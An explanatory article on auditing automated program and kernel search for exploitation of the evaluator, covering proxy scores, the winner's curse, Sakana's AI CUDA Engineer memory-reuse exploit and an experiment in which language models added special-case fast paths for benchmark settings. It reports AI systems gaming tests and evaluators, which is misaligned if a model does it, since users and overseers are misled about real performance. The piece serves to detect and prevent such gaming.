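# Auditing the results of automated search for exploitation of the evaluator

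## How an automated search comes to exploit its evaluator

In an automated search, a computer generates many candidate programs, proofs, mathematical constructions or molecules, scores each one and keeps the best. Engineers were evolving electronic circuits this way by the early 2000s. Large language models, which write working code on request, have since made the method far more general. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which pairs such a model with an automatic evaluator and improved on the best known results for several mathematical problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a later system of the same kind that improves a population of programs in a loop that imitates natural selection.

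All automated search systems depend on an automatic score. The search keeps high-scoring attempts whether they do the task well or happen to benefit from a flaw in the scoring. Auditing a result means determining which of these explains its score before anyone relies on it.

### Propose, score, select, repeat

A search loop repeatedly proposes candidates, scores them and builds on the best. A candidate is one program, proof, construction or design. The evaluator is the code, model or procedure that scores each candidate, and the harness is the software that runs the candidates and the evaluator. When the budget runs out, the search returns the highest-scoring candidate, called the winner.

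Best-of-n sampling runs this loop once. A language model independently writes n answers to the same problem, an evaluator scores them, and the user receives the top one. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) calls this the default way to get better answers from a model without retraining it. The evaluator is often a reward model, a second neural network that estimates how good an answer is.

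Evolutionary program search repeats the same round hundreds or thousands of times. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) divides a round into five stages. The harness picks a parent program from a stored pool, favouring high scores. It builds a prompt from the parent's code, the problem description and instructions for improvement. The language model replies with a change to the code. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it. A database stores the program and its score for the next round. Because an early high scorer can crowd out other programs, many systems keep several separate pools, called islands, and copy the best programs between them only occasionally. The simplest version stores only the current best program. Each round, it proposes one revision and keeps whichever program scores higher.

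Both forms are in serious use, and the simpler one is often nearly as good. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) replayed 600 logged evolutionary runs and found that one evolutionary proposal required about six times as much text processing as one independent sample. When both methods had the same budget and invalid programs were excluded, evolution outperformed independent sampling by 5% or less on 12 of 15 pairings of task and method.

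### Proxy score and true score

The proxy score is the number the search uses to choose among candidates. The true score is how well a candidate does what the user wants, or the best available measurement of it. In one task from Oved and colleagues' runs, programs had to schedule 300 database transactions for high throughput. The program with the highest proxy score reached five times the baseline by scheduling only three of the transactions, so its true score was close to zero.

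An exploit is a candidate program that earns a high proxy score through a flaw in the evaluator rather than by doing the task. Such flaws are easy to leave in. Three of the five scorers that Oved and colleagues examined gave valid scores to programs that skipped most of the work.

Overfitting, unlike exploitation of the evaluator, needs no flaw in the scoring code. A candidate overfits when the search has tuned it to the measured cases, so that the gain is absent on other cases. For example, a program for a graphics processor may be correct and fast on the three array sizes in the benchmark but slow on a fourth. In practice, someone has to read the code to know which failure has occurred. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) read the code of programs whose gains vanished on new settings and classified them as gamed, overfit or benign. The benign programs were real improvements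 whose gains could not show on the new settings because the hardware was already running at its limit.

Could one build a proxy that is safe to optimise? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the question a formal shape. They call a proxy unhackable if increasing the expected proxy score can never decrease the expected true score. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and the things compared are policies, meaning rules for choosing actions. Candidates in a search play the same part. Write J₁(π) for the true score of policy π and J₂(π) for its proxy score. The pair is hackable relative to a set of policies Π if Π contains two policies π and π′ with

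J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

and unhackable if it contains no such pair. Ties are harmless; a reversal is what counts.

Their example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth one point to the owner. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic (proxy 1, true 1) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, true 2). Without working through the combinations, it is hard to guess that leaving out one room is safe but leaving out two is not.

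Skalse and colleagues then prove that if Π contains every policy, including those that choose at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true score does or if one of the two scores is constant, which makes the proxy useless. For a finite set of policies, other unhackable proxies always exist. A search scores finitely many programs, so the impossibility result does not strictly apply to it. But whoever writes the evaluator would still have to rule out reversals among programs that nobody has written yet.

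Skalse and colleagues, who proposed the definition, describe it as arguably too strict, because it counts a reversal even where the search is very unlikely to find it, and a hackable proxy need not lead to any actual hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also finds the condition too restrictive, and argues that a definition must specify what makes a proxy reasonable and how low the true score has to fall. A looser definition is more useful for audits because an auditor can measure it. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) call it gaming when the proxy score rises systematically and the true score does not rise with it.

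### Why selection finds the flaw

Suppose that each candidate independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an exploit, and that any exploit outscores every legitimate candidate. The winner of a search over n candidates is an exploit unless all n are legitimate, so it is an exploit with probability 1 − 0.999^n. This is about 1% at n = 10, 63% at n = 1,000, and over 99.99% at n = 10,000. A developer who tests the evaluator on 50 programs therefore has only about a 5% chance of seeing an exploit, while a search over 10,000 candidates is almost certain to return one.

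Gui and colleagues derive the same expression as a general limit. If two evaluators behave identically except among the top fraction δ of scores, the average true scores of their winners can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n times the full range of the true score. When n is far below 1/δ, this limit is small, so the flaw hardly matters and trials at that scale will not reveal it.

Evolutionary search makes this problem worse because its candidates are not independent. Once an exploit has the top score, it becomes a favoured parent and its descendants inherit the exploit. In the worst of the transaction-scheduling runs, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit. The starting rate of exploits can also be far above one in 1,000. Ishibashi and colleagues had language models search for ways to pack 26 circles into a square to maximise the sum of their radii, while another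 model, the detector, read every candidate and flagged suspected exploits. When the stronger of two candidate-writing models was used, the detector flagged 7.8% of candidates in one configuration and 16.6% in another. With the detector switched off, the top recorded score passed 10 billion, although the best valid packing scores about 2.636.

An exploit with a very good but plausible score is more dangerous than one that scores 10 billion, because it is harder to notice, and averages are a poor way to detect it. Suppose 999 honest candidates each have a true score of 70 out of 100, and the evaluator gives its highest score to an exploit whose true score is zero. The average true score is 69.93, which looks healthy, but the winner is worthless. Checking 100 of the 1,000 candidates at random would miss the exploit nine times in ten. Gui and colleagues point out that tests of reward models mostly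 report averages of this sort, yet when a search picks the best of n = 64 candidates, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1% of scores. In one of their simulations, the evaluator had a rank accuracy (a measure of how well scores order candidates overall) of 0.828 even though a larger n made the winners worse.

### The winner's curse

A noisy evaluator will overstate the winner's quality even if it has no flaw for a candidate to exploit. Suppose each candidate's true quality follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the evaluator adds an independent error with the same distribution. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal averages about 2.5, by the formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář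 and colleagues, 2024), so the top-scoring of 100 candidates has an average measured score of about 3.55. Because quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, the winner's true quality averages half of that, about 1.77.

The table shows both calculations, which rest on separate assumptions. The second column covers a rare exploit, and the last two columns cover noise alone.

| Candidates (n) | Chance that the winner is an exploit, at 1 in 1,000 | Winner's average measured score, noise only | Part of that score that is real |
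|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 5.45 | 2.72 |

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect for business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased, because choosing the maximum favours options whose errors happened to be positive. Statisticians also call this the winner's curse.

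*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for this effect in search loops. On fresh test items, the winner's score overstates its true quality on average by (1 − h²)·σ·κ. Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, κ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, and h² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. In the example above, h² is one half, σ is 1.41 and κ is 2.5, which gives 1.77 again.

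In one experiment, small language models rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time, and the loop kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 unseen questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the fixed set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Most rewrites after the first made performance worse, and only 4 to 39% of them, depending on the setting, improved on the version they were meant to replace. Under these conditions, a loop can record repeated gains while real performance declines.

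Testing on more questions corrects this kind of error but does not remove an exploit, because a program that returns a fake answer on 16 questions will also do so on 256.

In the noise example the winner's real quality still rises with n, only more slowly than its score. Whether that holds depends on how the errors behave at the extreme. Gui and colleagues show that with independent, normally distributed errors a larger n keeps helping, whereas with heavy-tailed errors, where very large mistakes are rare but not negligible, the winner's quality eventually sinks back to that of a random candidate. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If wrong answers have a lower mean score but a wider spread, correct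 answers win at small n and wrong ones at large n. For normal distributions the crossover lies near

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, with c for correct and w for wrong. With standard deviations of 1 for correct and 1.5 for wrong answers, a gap of 1.5 between the means puts the crossover near 90 samples, and a gap of 2 puts it near 3,000. The crossover is where the best wrong score catches up with the best correct one, and accuracy starts to fall before that: if half of all answers are correct, it peaks well short of the crossover in both cases. A team that tested only a handful of samples would see accuracy rise and have no warning. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point beyond which true quality falls the hacking threshold.

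Such downturns were rare in the public sets of answers that Gui and colleagues examined, and they occurred only in code generation.

These results are special cases of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) uses a standard division of the law into four modes: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The winner's curse is regressional, and a failure in the far tail is extremal. The paper cautions that the mode cannot be identified from a gap between proxy and target alone.

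### No intent is needed

This arithmetic does not depend on what the proposer is trying to do. Skalse and colleagues mention a circuit from 2002, evolved without a language model, that was supposed to contain an oscillator and instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers. More recently, *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which entries to discard when the memory a language model uses for intermediate results runs short of space. The search produced a program that discarded nothing. Its code lacked the final step that cuts the list to the permitted length, and because the evaluator did not check the length, this ordinary mistake became an advantage.

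Gallego found the same with three leading language models in a simple loop that kept the better program at each step. No prompt asked the models to cheat, but the winning programs repeatedly contained special branches for the benchmark's own settings. Gallego concludes that selection pressure was enough to produce this behaviour. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour. It mostly leaves out staged tests of misconduct, and the researchers involved in the cases had usually been working on something else.

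The proposer's ability seems to affect how often a search exploits its evaluator. In the circle-packing runs, the detector flagged no candidates from the weaker model. That model wrote only about 100 candidates per run, but at the lower of the stronger model's exploit rates, about eight of them would have been exploits, so the small number hardly explains the difference. This evidence comes from only one task, with two runs per configuration.

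### Five ways to check

A held-out test is one whose cases and results never enter the search. It is the natural remedy for overfitting, and it also exposes exploits that work only on the cases used in the search. It becomes less effective if people repeatedly check its results and adjust the search in response.

New cases will not reveal a flaw in the scoring if the same code scores them. Detecting such a flaw calls for an independent evaluator, one built so that it is unlikely to share the first evaluator's flaws. When Oved and colleagues re-ran the scheduling programs and counted the transactions each one placed, the apparent fivefold advantage of one search method over independent sampling shrank to 2%.

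A gold-standard check is the most trustworthy test available, such as a laboratory experiment on a molecule or a software check of every step of a proof. It is usually too slow or expensive to run on every candidate, so researchers run it only on the few that score highest.

People can also read the winning program and the logs of the run that produced it for signs that it does something other than the task. Language-model judges, which are models prompted to grade a candidate or determine whether it is an exploit, now do much of this reading. The detector in the circle-packing runs was such a judge.

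The last check tracks the proxy–true gap, the difference between proxy score and true score, during the search. It requires scoring at least a sample of candidates with a better measure than the proxy. Akter and colleagues tested a similar check while training language models, tracking how well an automatic judge's scores agreed with human ratings. For one judge, the correlation fell from 0.84 at the first of ten checkpoints to 0.61 at the last. Their monitor raised an alarm at the fourth checkpoint. Across all their experiments, the alarm typically came three checkpoints before human raters noticed any decline.

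## Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer: a false speed-up found by outsiders

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that its automated search had made common programs for graphics processors 10 to 100 times faster. Within days, outside users showed that one of the largest gains came from a flaw in the evaluator. The flaw is simple, and several easy checks would have exposed it before publication.

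### What the system searched for

A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU) and carries out one step of a larger computation, such as multiplying two matrices. Most neural networks are written in PyTorch, a Python library that comes with ready-made kernels. Programmers who want more speed write their own in CUDA, Nvidia's programming framework for its GPUs.

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) describes how Sakana's system automated this work on 250 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark from Stanford. Each task is a piece of PyTorch code, called the reference, and the goal is a faster kernel that gives the same output. Language models first translated the reference into a working CUDA kernel. An evolutionary search then tried to speed it up, sampling 40 kernels per task. The prompts included up to five earlier kernels that had passed the correctness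 test, sorted from slowest to fastest. The system also archived successful kernels and could use them as examples in prompts for similar tasks, so an exploit that passed the test could spread from one task to another.

The evaluator checked correctness by comparing the candidate's output with the reference's, allowing small numerical differences. It measured speed-up by dividing PyTorch's running time by the candidate's on an Nvidia H100 GPU. According to *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), Sakana averaged its timings over 2,000 runs. Averaging reduces random noise but does not remove the effect of an exploit.

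### The announcement

*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports the company's main claims, that the system's kernels run 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch on common operations and up to five times faster than existing CUDA kernels. Sakana's project page listed larger speed-ups for two operations, 381-fold for instance normalisation (a step that rescales data inside a network) and 147-fold for multiplying lower-triangular matrices, whose entries above the diagonal are all zero.

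The same page reported a median speed-up of only 1.34 over all 250 tasks. The headline figure therefore came from the extreme end of the results, where selection concentrates exploits. Sakana also released about 30,000 kernels from its searches and described more than 17,000 of them as verified.

According to Halfacree's original article, Sakana had already met this kind of failure and thrown out some early results because the system had reused output from an earlier PyTorch run. There was also a public warning six days before the date on Sakana's paper, when the evaluation organisation METR published its own work on KernelBench. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) reports removing one result that was "way too fast". METR's researchers believed that the kernel had received the memory block in which the reference had left the correct answer.

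### How leftover memory passed the test

The lower-triangular kernel, presented as about 150 times faster than PyTorch, turned out to be about three times slower. A kernel that skips the multiplication is fast and wrong, so the slower figure can only describe code that really carries it out. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, porridgeraisin, explained how the false result arose. In order, the steps were:

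1. The harness ran the reference, which multiplied the two matrices and then set every entry above the diagonal to zero.
2. PyTorch kept the final result for the comparison but released the memory that held the intermediate product.
3. The candidate requested a block of the same size for its output. PyTorch supplied the block it had just released, without clearing it.
4. The candidate returned that block without computing the product.
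5. The harness compared the block with the reference's final result and found that they matched.

The match in the last step occurs because the product of two lower-triangular matrices is itself lower-triangular, so the intermediate product already equals the final answer. A stricter numerical tolerance would not have caught the error, because the leftover answer was exactly right.

Running the candidate before the reference prevents the third step, because the correct answer is not yet in memory. A kernel that computes nothing then returns zeros or unrelated data and fails the comparison. However, if the harness runs several trials in one process with the same inputs, an answer left over from the first trial can still let such a kernel pass the second. Using fresh inputs for each trial prevents this, as does running the candidate in a separate process or overwriting free memory with an invalid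 value before the candidate starts.

Two benchmark runs of the kernel had also given conflicting results, one 150 times faster and the other three times slower, and that alone should have stopped publication. Timings of the same code on the same GPU normally vary a little, but a factor of 450 is far too large to be noise. When two measurements differ this much, at least one did not measure the intended computation, and averaging them or choosing the better one is meaningless until someone finds the cause.

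Leftover data in memory can also hide an unintentional bug. Wafer, a company that tests machine-written kernels, found a kernel that read past the end of its allotted memory and used whatever data was there. Wafer's harness now runs each kernel twice and requires the outputs to match bit for bit. It also empties PyTorch's store of released memory between timing runs. The bitwise test can reject some legitimate kernels because they add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the last digits.

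### Sakana's statement and revisions

By 24 February, four days after the date on the paper, Sakana had published a statement, which Halfacree added to his article. Sakana confirmed that the system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases", and that it could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company said it had made the harness more robust and would revise the paper, and wrote, "We deeply apologize for our oversight to our readers." Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, reported the exploit the same day. David Ha, Sakana's chief executive, told Nikkei Asia that preliminary new results showed gains closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

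The revised paper credits a Twitter user, main_horse, with helping to identify the exploit, and says that it affected "a small percentage of cases". The two most spectacular claims are gone:

| Task | Announced speed-up | Speed-up in the revised paper's main results |
|---|---|---|
| Instance normalisation | 381 | 4.13 |
| Lower-triangular matrix multiplication | 147 | 0.77 |
| Diagonal matrix multiplication | about 57 | about 57 |

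A value of 0.77 means that the best kernel was slower than PyTorch. Yet in a separate experiment on combining earlier kernels, the revised paper reports 4.41 for the same lower-triangular task under one setting, and 0.49 and 0.65 under the other two. The high value is possible in principle, because skipping the zeros leaves about a sixth of the multiplications, and a kernel that used the hardware as efficiently as PyTorch does could be up to six times faster. Still, the experiment should be rerun because 4.41 is so far from the other results.

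The revision also kept KernelBench's tasks unchanged, and it reported checks of its top kernels for accuracy and for trivial or exploitative code. Seven months later, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined the tasks themselves and listed more than 80 of the 200 in the first two levels as compromised. In some, for example, the reference implementation did needless work, or the correct output hardly depended on the input. All four second-level kernels highlighted in the revision came from tasks on this list. A newer version of the search achieved an average speed-up of 3.13x on the 200 tasks, which fell to 1.49x when the compromised tasks were excluded.

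The September paper also introduced a harness, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several starting states and input settings and measures running time in more than one way. Sakana has since replaced the text of its original announcement page with the paper's abstract.

### What the KernelBench maintainers changed

The benchmark's maintainers responded to such cases in Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an updated release. They list four exploits that had come up repeatedly:

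- The program contains no new kernel and calls PyTorch or an Nvidia library instead.
- The program contains a new kernel but never runs it.
- The kernel computes nothing, and the harness reads the reference's answer from reused memory.
- The kernel does its work where the timer does not see it, for instance in a separate queue of GPU operations, called a stream.

METR had met the last problem too. It discarded 17 solutions that used several streams because it could not time them reliably.

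The maintainers also changed the size of the tasks. On an H100, dozens of the originals finished within microseconds, so the fixed time needed to start a kernel could make up most of the measurement. The new versions are meant to take 1 to 15 milliseconds. One simple operation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. The release also repairs many tasks whose output was nearly constant and adds an optional tool that draws test inputs from several probability distributions. Inputs still come from a normal distribution unless users turn the tool on.

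The maintainers still do not trust the automatic score. They report that new exploits appear after they fix the known ones, and they recommend carefully inspecting any output with a high score.

### Comparing a claim with the hardware's limit

The same release explains how to test whether a claimed speed is physically possible. A kernel has to move its data and do its arithmetic, and the GPU's specifications cap the rate of both. Its running time therefore cannot be shorter than

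t_min = max(bytes moved / memory bandwidth, operations / peak arithmetic rate).

The maintainers' example multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of two-byte numbers on an H100. Reading both inputs and writing the output moves about 100 megabytes, which takes at least 0.03 milliseconds at the memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. The multiplication needs about 137 billion operations, which take at least 0.14 milliseconds at the peak rate of 990 trillion per second. The larger figure is the limit, so a reported time below 0.14 milliseconds means something is wrong. Real kernels rarely get close to the limit, so a time just above it also deserves a closer look.

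A similar calculation shows how the method could have distinguished Sakana's false claim from a genuine one. Suppose that PyTorch takes 4 milliseconds to multiply lower-triangular matrices of the same size, but with four-byte numbers. (The maintainers give 3.81 milliseconds for their enlarged square multiplication.) Even a kernel that reads only the non-zero half of each input has to move about 134 megabytes, which takes 0.04 milliseconds. No kernel could then be more than 100 times faster than PyTorch, so a 147-fold speed-up would be impossible even if the arithmetic took no time.

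The same limit on speed-up applies to multiplying by a diagonal matrix. Only that matrix's diagonal entries matter, so the kernel reads one full matrix and writes another, again about 134 megabytes. A speed-up of 57 is within the limit and has a sound explanation. The reference builds a full matrix and multiplies everything, including the zeros, whereas a good kernel just scales each row. *CUDA-L1* (2025), a paper on another automated system, reports a speed-up of 64 from this simplification. A very large speed-up is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove an exploit.

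The method depends on counting the work correctly. An auditor who counted the reference's operations, instead of those the task requires, would set the minimum runtime too high and could reject the legitimate diagonal kernel. With small arrays, a legitimate kernel can also run faster than a minimum calculated from main memory speed if the data are already in the chip's fast cache from an earlier run.

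### What these checks miss

Rerunning a kernel, reversing the order, clearing memory and calculating the physical limit all cost little compared with the search, for which Sakana paid about $15 per kernel in model fees. Together, these checks would very probably have caught the lower-triangular result. They work less well when a kernel gives the right output on a badly designed task.

Lange, Sun and colleagues give an example with a speed-up of about 124 times. The task runs a three-dimensional convolution, averages the result down to a single value at each position, and applies softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the correct output is the same for every input, and the winning kernel only writes that constant. It passes in any run order and with clean memory. Comparing its speed with the physical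 limit is also inconclusive, because the result depends on whether the auditor counts the convolution that the task describes or only the work needed to produce the output. An auditor can expose the problem by feeding in different inputs and noticing that the reference's output does not change. METR filtered out tasks on this basis before Sakana's announcement.

The diagonal kernel is harder to classify. Lange, Sun and colleagues present their version, with a speed-up of 51, as an exploit, while *CUDA-L1* presents the same idea as an achievement. The kernel does the task correctly for every diagonal matrix, so it is not an exploit in the sense used here, but its score is a poor measure of skill because the reference is very inefficient. Timing the kernel against a competently written reference would show how much of the gain is useful.

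Modest exploits can also go undetected. Under the assumptions above, the ceiling was a speed-up of 100, so a kernel that falsely appeared 20 times faster would not look impossible. Loose tolerances can also let incorrect kernels pass. KernelBench originally accepted errors of up to 0.01, so a kernel returning only zeros would pass any task whose correct outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01. METR removed such tasks, and *The FM Agent* (2025) reduced the tolerance to 0.0001.

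A program that copies the reference or calls PyTorch's own kernels gives correct output and plausible, repeatable timings, so reading its code is the only way to tell that the search produced nothing new. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a language model on KernelBench tasks, found such copying and added fixed rules to block it. More than a year after Sakana's release, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* still had to screen the company's kernels before using them for comparison. For each of 59 tasks, it reviewed the code of the fastest supposedly correct kernel, and if that kernel was an exploit or merely called PyTorch, it rejected it and moved on to the next fastest. The paper took the speed-ups from Sakana's records without running the kernels, so it would have missed any timing error that left no trace in the code.

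Finally, all of these reruns use the benchmark's own array sizes, so they cannot reveal overfitting to those sizes.

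## GPU kernels tested on settings the search never saw

In August 2026 Gallego tested for overfitting with 22 kernel-writing tasks, changing the array size in some tasks and the input data or the arithmetic in others. Of the 53 winning kernels that beat the starting program on the measured settings, 16 failed on one new setting. Fourteen of these were no faster than the starting program, or faster by too little to count, and the other two gave wrong answers. An audit of the code and logs then assigned a cause to each failure.

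### The tasks and the search loop

Language models wrote the kernels in Metal, Apple's counterpart to CUDA, and the kernels ran on Apple's M1 Pro chip. *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) had introduced ten of the tasks three months earlier. These are scientific computing tasks, including simulations of heat, waves, fluids and molecules. The other 12 form a new suite, Metal-ZK, named after zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Its tasks are the hashes, transforms and multiplications that such proofs and related cryptography need. The models' training data contained very few Metal versions of these programs, so the models could not simply reproduce a good one.

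Each task comes with a working starting kernel and four configurations. A configuration fixes whatever can vary within the task, such as the array size, the number system or the distribution of the input data. The search measures kernels on three of the configurations, and the fourth stays hidden until the search is over.

The experiment used Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Each run used one model on one task, with the simplest kind of search loop, which stores only the current best kernel (the incumbent). In every round the model received the task text, its last attempt, the incumbent and their measured results, and wrote a challenger. Most runs lasted 10 to 15 rounds. The harness then ran the final incumbent on the hidden configuration as a held-out test.

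A kernel receives the configuration's parameters when it runs, and the task text requires it to work for whatever values it receives. This design is common in real software, but it also lets a kernel check which configuration it is running on and behave differently on each.

### Two scores for each kernel

Let f(k, c) be the speed of kernel k on configuration c, as a fraction of the most the hardware could achieve. Let χ(k, c) be 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is not. The cryptographic kernels have to match the reference exactly, while most of the scientific ones may differ by a small tolerance. The search selects on

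S(k) = [f(k, c₁) · f(k, c₂) · f(k, c₃)]^(1/3) × χ(k, c₁) · χ(k, c₂) · χ(k, c₃),

which is the geometric mean of the three visible speeds, or zero if any output is wrong. This is the proxy score. The score on the hidden configuration c* is

Φ(k) = f(k, c*) × χ(k, c*),

and it serves as the measurement of the true score. Dividing the winner's score by the starting kernel's gives a speed-up, one for the visible configurations and one for the hidden one. Gallego counts a visible speed-up of at least 1.05 as a win, and says that the win transfers if the hidden speed-up also reaches 1.05.

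### Sixteen gains that did not transfer

Of the 65 completed runs, 53 produced a win, and 16 of those wins (30%) failed to transfer. The failures were nine of the 32 wins in the cryptographic suite and seven of the 21 in the scientific suite. Treating the wins as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 44%, but the real uncertainty is larger because the three models worked on the same tasks.

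The failures also differ greatly in severity. Two winners gave wrong answers. Another ran at about a quarter of the starting kernel's speed, and one ran at about a third. Eight more were 3 to 12% slower than the starting kernel, and the last four were within 2% of its speed.

The audit sorted the 16 by cause:

- Nine were tuned to the measured configuration. Their code is correct everywhere, but only the part that the visible configurations use is fast.
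- Two were wrong on cases that the search never ran.
- Three were fitted to the statistics of the visible cases, for example to evenly spread input data, without checking which configuration was running.
- Two were benign, because the hidden configuration left no room for a speed-up.

Gallego describes the first two groups as gamed and the third as overfit. By the definitions used here, most of the nine tuned kernels are also overfit, since they compute the right answer and the scoring code has no flaw. The reason to call them gamed is that the task text asked for kernels that work in general.

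A language model, Claude Fable 5, graded the kernels from the complete records of each run. It had to cite specific code or a measurement for every verdict, and Gallego reviewed the results. A second model graded the 16 failures and five other cases without seeing the first grades. The two models agreed on 15 of the 21 cases, a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect). The second model graded two of the nine tuned kernels as overfit and two of the three overfit ones as benign. Its grades give 7 tuned, 3 overfit and 4 benign kernels, instead of 9, 3 and 2, with the remaining group unchanged at 2. The failures were measured, so they don't depend on the grader, but the share of them that counts as gaming does.

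A speed-up was achievable on the hidden configurations. In each task below, one model's winning kernel failed on them, but at least one other model's kept a gain. Each cell gives the speed-up on the visible configurations, then on the hidden ones.

| Task | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck | 8.14 → 0.90 | 7.27 → 0.93 | 10.1 → 4.28 |
| Carry-less multiplication | 2.10 → 0.34 | 3.44 → 4.13 | 4.25 → 4.49 |
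| Table lookup proof | 44.0 → 4.80 | 36.5 → wrong | 46.0 → 27.2 |
| Random sampling | 10.6 → wrong | 10.7 → 17.6 | 7.19 → 18.6 |
| Fourier transform | 1.03 → 1.12 | 1.19 → 1.20 | 2.95 → 0.23 |

### Sumcheck: a fast path for the benchmark's case

Sumcheck is a protocol for proving the value of a very long sum of products. In each round, the kernel pairs up the entries in each of d tables of numbers. Each pair defines a straight line that equals the first entry at 0 and the second entry at 1. At each of the points 0, 1, …, d, the kernel multiplies the values of d lines, one from each table, and adds up these products over all pairs.

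All visible configurations had d = 2. For the pairs (a₀, a₁) and (b₀, b₁), the kernel then needs only three products:

a₀b₀, a₁b₁ and (2a₁ − a₀)(2b₁ − b₀).

The last one follows because a line through a₀ at 0 and a₁ at 1 reaches 2a₁ − a₀ at 2. In its fourth round, Opus added a branch that runs when d equals 2 and does only these three multiplications. A general loop handles every other value of d, and the search gave no incentive to speed that loop up. In its comment on the change, Opus called d = 2 "the benchmark case".

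The hidden configuration had d = 3, so the kernel skipped the fast branch and ran at 0.90 times the speed of the starting kernel. Saturated hardware cannot explain this result, because GPT-5.5's winner was more than four times faster than the starting kernel on the same configuration.

The hidden configuration also used a different prime field, a number system in which results wrap around at a fixed prime, so a single hidden score cannot show whether the degree or the field caused the slowdown. When Gallego repeated the Opus run, the new winner had no branch on d, yet its speed-ups were similar, at 5.3 on the visible settings and 0.89 on the hidden configuration. Opus had rewritten multiplication for the visible field and left the other field's version unchanged. Tests that varied the degree and the field separately showed that the field caused the slowdown. The two winners therefore failed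 on the hidden configuration for different reasons, and an auditor who looked only for the first winner's branch would have missed the problem in the second.

### Carry-less multiplication: a slowdown with no suspicious line

Carry-less multiplication works like long multiplication in binary, except that the additions never carry into the next column. Encryption standards use it, but Apple's GPUs have no instruction for it, so a kernel must build it from simpler operations. The visible configurations multiply 128-bit numbers, while the hidden one multiplies 256-bit numbers, each of which the kernel treats as two 128-bit halves.

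Both modes call the same subroutine for multiplying 64-bit pieces. Opus rewrote it to use a small table of 16 precomputed values for each thread, a thread being one of the many parallel workers on a GPU. A 128-bit product needs three copies of the subroutine per thread, and in that mode the new version made the kernel 2.10 times faster. In the hidden mode, a product (a₀, a₁) × (b₀, b₁) has the two halves

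c₀ = a₀b₀ + α·a₁b₁ and c₁ = a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ + a₁b₁,

where α is a constant. That takes five 128-bit multiplications, counting the one by α, and so 15 copies of the subroutine. Their tables no longer fit in the thread's registers, the small and very fast memory next to the arithmetic units. The overflow goes to slower memory, and the kernel runs at 0.34 times the speed of the starting one, with every output correct.

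The kernel contains no branch on the configuration, and in ten rounds of written reasoning Opus never mentioned the 256-bit mode. Gallego thinks no reading of the code would reveal the fault. A specialist who knew about the other mode might become suspicious, but the size of the slowdown depends on how the compiler assigns registers, so only a timed run can measure it. Gallego saw this failure only once. In a repeat of the run, all ten new candidates were correct but slower than the starting kernel, so there was no speedup to test.

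### Wrong answers and unusual data

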